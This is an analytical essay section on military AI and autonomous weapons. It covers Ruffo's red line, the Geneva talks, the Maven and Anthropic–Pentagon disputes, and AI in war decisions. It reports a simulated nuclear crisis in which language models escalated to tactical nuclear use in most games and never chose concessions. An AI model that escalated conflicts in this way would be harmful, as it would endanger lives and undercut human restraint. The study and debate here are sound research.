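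Phalanx, the gun turret that defends ships, is a harder case for Ruffo. Müller and Simpson point out that it can already identify and attack incoming missiles by itself, using criteria that an operator has set. Her red line, read literally, forbids this, although a missile is not a person and a crew may have only seconds to react. She could apply the line only to attacks on human beings. But Phalanx can also engage aircraft and boats, which can have people aboard, so someone would still need a rule about when to switch it on.

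The students at the École de guerre économique (EGE) agree with Ruffo on the main point. They recommend that France neither develop nor use fully autonomous lethal weapons, and they quote her remark that our responsibility for a technology should match its capacities. But they think it is a mistake to fix human control at one point, such as by requiring a human to approve every shot. Many people and machines share a targeting decision, and the students call the single point of human decision a "fiction". They would judge control over the whole cycle by how predictable the system is, whether someone can step in, which targets it may attack, and where and for how long it may operate.

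Ruffo also wants checks long before the shot, so she and the students agree on much of this. They may disagree about a munition that patrols an empty stretch of sea for one hour and can attack only warships. The students write that automation can remove direct human intervention without making human control ineffective, and the munition might pass on that principle. It fails under Ruffo's rule, though the students also require control at the stage when the system selects and attacks a target, so they may agree with her after all. A practical danger of distributed control is that each person may assume somebody else did the checking.

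### The talks in Geneva

States would have to agree to a prohibition like Ruffo's, and in November 2026 they did not. According to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

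Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft said states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the draft contained neither, and the states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal force open.

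Belgium, Ruffo's own country, wanted more, and before the meeting had joined six other states in proposing to launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that earlier in the year the Belgian delegation complained that the diplomats' "bubble" had to produce something that affected the real world.

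France is more cautious. It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts weapons with some autonomous functions under human control, a distinction its defence ethics committee drew in 2021. In September 2025, France and Belgium were among 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes. Yet according to the EGE students, Human Rights Watch counts France among the powers slowing a treaty down. The students defend France's preference for Geneva, arguing that consensus would bind the major military powers too. This defence looks weaker after November, because the consensus rule allowed those powers to keep binding language out.

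A 2021 European Union regulation already binds both countries. It bars the European Defence Fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but does not restrict what the two armies buy with their own money.

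## Companies, states and the decision to go to war

Armies mostly buy artificial intelligence from private companies, or rent the servers it runs on. In *Avons-nous le choix d’utiliser l’IA en temps de guerre*, Ruffo asks how this affects the companies' staff and the state. She then moves from the decision to fire a single shot to the decision to start a war.

### Firms as targets

Armies are interested in Amazon and Microsoft, which do not sell weapons, because they can store the data that trains military software. Ruffo points out that a company that sells technology to equip weapons, or just to support them, could become a lawful military target, like an arms factory. People who assemble bombs may know that their workplace could be a target, but she doubts that people who write code or look after a server do. She says the minimum ethical requirement is to make sure that they fully consent.

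The legal point holds for buildings and machines. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an enemy may attack an object that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that processes targeting data could easily qualify. But the technicians inside remain civilians, and they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The enemy may not target them at home, and must weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage of attacking the data centre.

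Consent doesn't change any of this, though it is unfair to expose people to a risk they don't know about. The staff's consent also doesn't cover others at risk, such as a hospital that may keep its records on the same servers or families who may live next door. Ruffo also asks whether an army that trains its software on civilians' private data still respects the principle of discrimination. She leaves the question open, and lawyers disagree about whether data count as a protected civilian object.

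### Programmers and mercenaries

Ruffo thinks that if companies and their staff knowingly build weapons that soldiers cannot effectively supervise, the result may resemble the use of private militias. The state would be handing part of its monopoly of legitimate force to a firm. She asks how far the programmers fit the definition of a mercenary, citing three of its elements: a financial motive, taking part in combat, and no official tie to the warring parties.

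Article 47 of the 1977 protocol has six conditions, and a mercenary must meet all of them. This is how a programmer would fare who works for a company at home while their country is at war:

| Condition | The programmer |
|---|---|
| Someone recruited them specially to fight in the conflict | No, the company hired them to write software |
| They take a direct part in hostilities | Usually not, though adjusting a weapon's targeting during an attack might count |
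| They act essentially for private gain, for much more pay than comparable soldiers | Perhaps, but motives vary and few soldiers do a comparable job |
| They are neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of territory it controls | No |
| They do not belong to a warring party's armed forces | Yes |
| No neutral state sent them on official duty as a member of its armed forces | Yes |

The nationality condition alone excludes most programmers from the definition of a mercenary. Calling them mercenaries would also change little, since the main legal effect is that a captured mercenary has no right to prisoner-of-war status, which hardly matters to someone in an office far from the front.

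Ruffo's political argument doesn't depend on the label. States have bought arms from private makers for centuries and kept their monopoly of force, because a rifle maker doesn't choose whom the soldier shoots. A company that trains a targeting system partly chooses the targets, through the examples it collects and the errors it tolerates. But the state keeps its power if officers can inspect and reject those choices. If the programmers were civil servants, the state would keep its monopoly, but soldiers would understand the weapon no better. So the comparison gives Ruffo another reason to demand effective human supervision, but little reason to keep companies out of defence.

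### From Maven to Anthropic

Ruffo takes her example of programmers who refused from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google took a contract for it in 2017. The next year about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Ruffo notes that they left because they did not want to help build something meant to harm people, not because they feared becoming targets. She thinks that when machines replace soldiers at the front, the moral decision moves back towards the machines' designers. Their conscience may be the last thing, apart from the authority of the state, that can stop an autonomous weapon.

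The protest led Google to let its Maven contract lapse in 2019 and to promise not to develop AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google deleted the promise in February 2025.

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, published an AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services. The management of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to accept this language without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

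Anthropic's chief executive gave the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He did not condemn autonomous weapons in the same way, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

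The next day Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Breaking Defense (2026), Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Yet WFMD, a local station, reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Parnell had also said it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the dispute was more about who sets the limits on how the models are used than about what those limits should be.

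Anthropic went to court and has so far won one case and lost another. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled the government's measures illegal. She found that they came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon may still choose another supplier, but it may neither order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic nor stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

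Anthropic's narrower case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain and the wider ban is no longer in force, but both results could still change.

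Ruffo told Legros in March, before any of these rulings, that it was "terrifying" for a private company to have to remind one of the world's oldest democracies of human rights and the limits of war. She was also partly reassured that a start-up had set ethical limits instead of pursuing only profit. But she said such choices should not depend on a company, which can change its ethics at any moment. She wanted citizens to debate them, especially around elections.

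Google's deletion of its promise supports her view. Amodei's statement does too, because his objection is about reliability and, unlike Ruffo's red line, would no longer apply once the models were reliable.

Her appeal to citizens also helps the government's side, because Americans elected their president. Trump said the country would never let a company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", and Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the government. Ruffo could answer that an election does not settle every later question, and that a contract negotiated in private is not a public debate. Congress could pass a law on autonomous weapons that would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers. For now, "any lawful use" permits a lot, since no treaty specifically forbids such weapons.

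### Software that decides on war

According to the 2020 article, letting AI decide when to start a war would be an even worse use of it. Ruffo imagines someone training a program on the work of the American political scientist Graham Allison, though Allison himself had no such plan. Allison studied sixteen cases from the last five centuries in which a rising power alarmed an established one, and coined the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger of war in such cases. Ruffo objects that sixteen cases are too few to learn from, that simulated cases added to them might be unreliable, and that mathematical complexity or military secrecy would hide how the program reached its result.

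She writes that thirteen of the sixteen cases ended in war. Allison counts twelve in *Destined for War* (2017). His four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990.

The slip hardly affects her argument. Even if the sixteen cases were a random sample, which they are not, twelve wars would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A bigger problem is her claim that a program trained on these cases would "inevitably" start a war. The training would teach it to predict war, but its recommendations would depend on the goal its programmers had set. If that goal was to avoid war, the four cases that did not end in war would be the most useful data.

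Ruffo's other objections come from the just war tradition, which allows war only as a last resort and only on the decision of a competent authority. Data on how often earlier rivals fought cannot show whether a government has tried every alternative to war. The objection about authority would apply however accurate the program was and however much data it had, because a program holds no public office.

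Software that only advises is much closer to reality. Ruffo reports that the American military bought Libratus, a poker program that can bluff, for ten million dollars to help with strategic decisions. She advises great caution with such systems, even under human supervision, to leave diplomacy a chance. Poker is an odd model for war because one player wins what the other loses, whereas both sides can lose a war.

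She also wrote in 2020 that the United States seemed to be seriously considering AI for nuclear launch decisions. Her source was a news report about a proposal by American experts, which was not government policy. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of automation argue that new missiles leave leaders too little time, and that a machine could guarantee retaliation. In reply, Ruffo cites the case of Petrov, who had the time and knowledge to doubt a false alarm.

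### A simulated nuclear crisis

Ruffo also told Legros that an experiment at King's College London had shown that AI systems do not share human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

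On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

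At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the threat of a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Adding a deadline to open-ended games raised GPT-5.2's use of tactical weapons from 17% of games to all of them, and its win rate from 0% to 75%.

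The experiment had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more reluctant under the same rules. Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But real leaders do not get points for escalating, and their decisions can kill people. An earlier study that Payne cites gives Ruffo better support. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. Newer models have since replaced all three used in the experiment.

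Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the experiment did not test software that recognises targets. The experiment still helps Ruffo's case for trained supervisors. An officer who had seen GPT-5.2 play only open-ended games would have thought it a cautious adviser, but real crises usually have deadlines.

### The arms race

Ruffo argues that autonomous weapons would give the country that built them only a short lead. Programs can be hacked and copied, so the weapons would spread much faster than nuclear bombs, and the country would soon face them itself. Fear of unpredictable rivals could also tempt governments into preventive attacks. This is her reply to the usual objection to restraint, that a country which abstains will lose to one that doesn't. She accepts that this fear of losing is why people ask whether they have a choice about military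 AI. She proposes developing only systems that respect the rules we would want others to follow when fighting us.

She illustrates the spread of weapons with the drone attack on Saudi oil plants in September 2019, which she attributes to Yemenis. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, but Washington blamed Iran, and UN investigators later concluded that the Houthis had not carried it out. The attack may therefore have been a state using its own weapons, which would make it a poor example of the spread of cheap copies.

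The argument against building a weapon because rivals could copy it is strongest when they could not have built it themselves. If they could, abstaining does not stop them, and the country that abstained may face the weapon without having one of its own. Rivals who steal the code also need drones, explosives and chips, although these are far easier to get than enriched uranium.

Ruffo's position is more defensible because an army would give up only the ability to fire without a human. She also encourages work on ways to disable hostile AI. The restriction weakens an army most in the cases that Müller and Simpson raised, when a fight is too fast for people or the radio link fails. Ruffo does not estimate how often these cases would occur, and an army that expects the enemy to jam its radio links would consider the restriction a serious loss.
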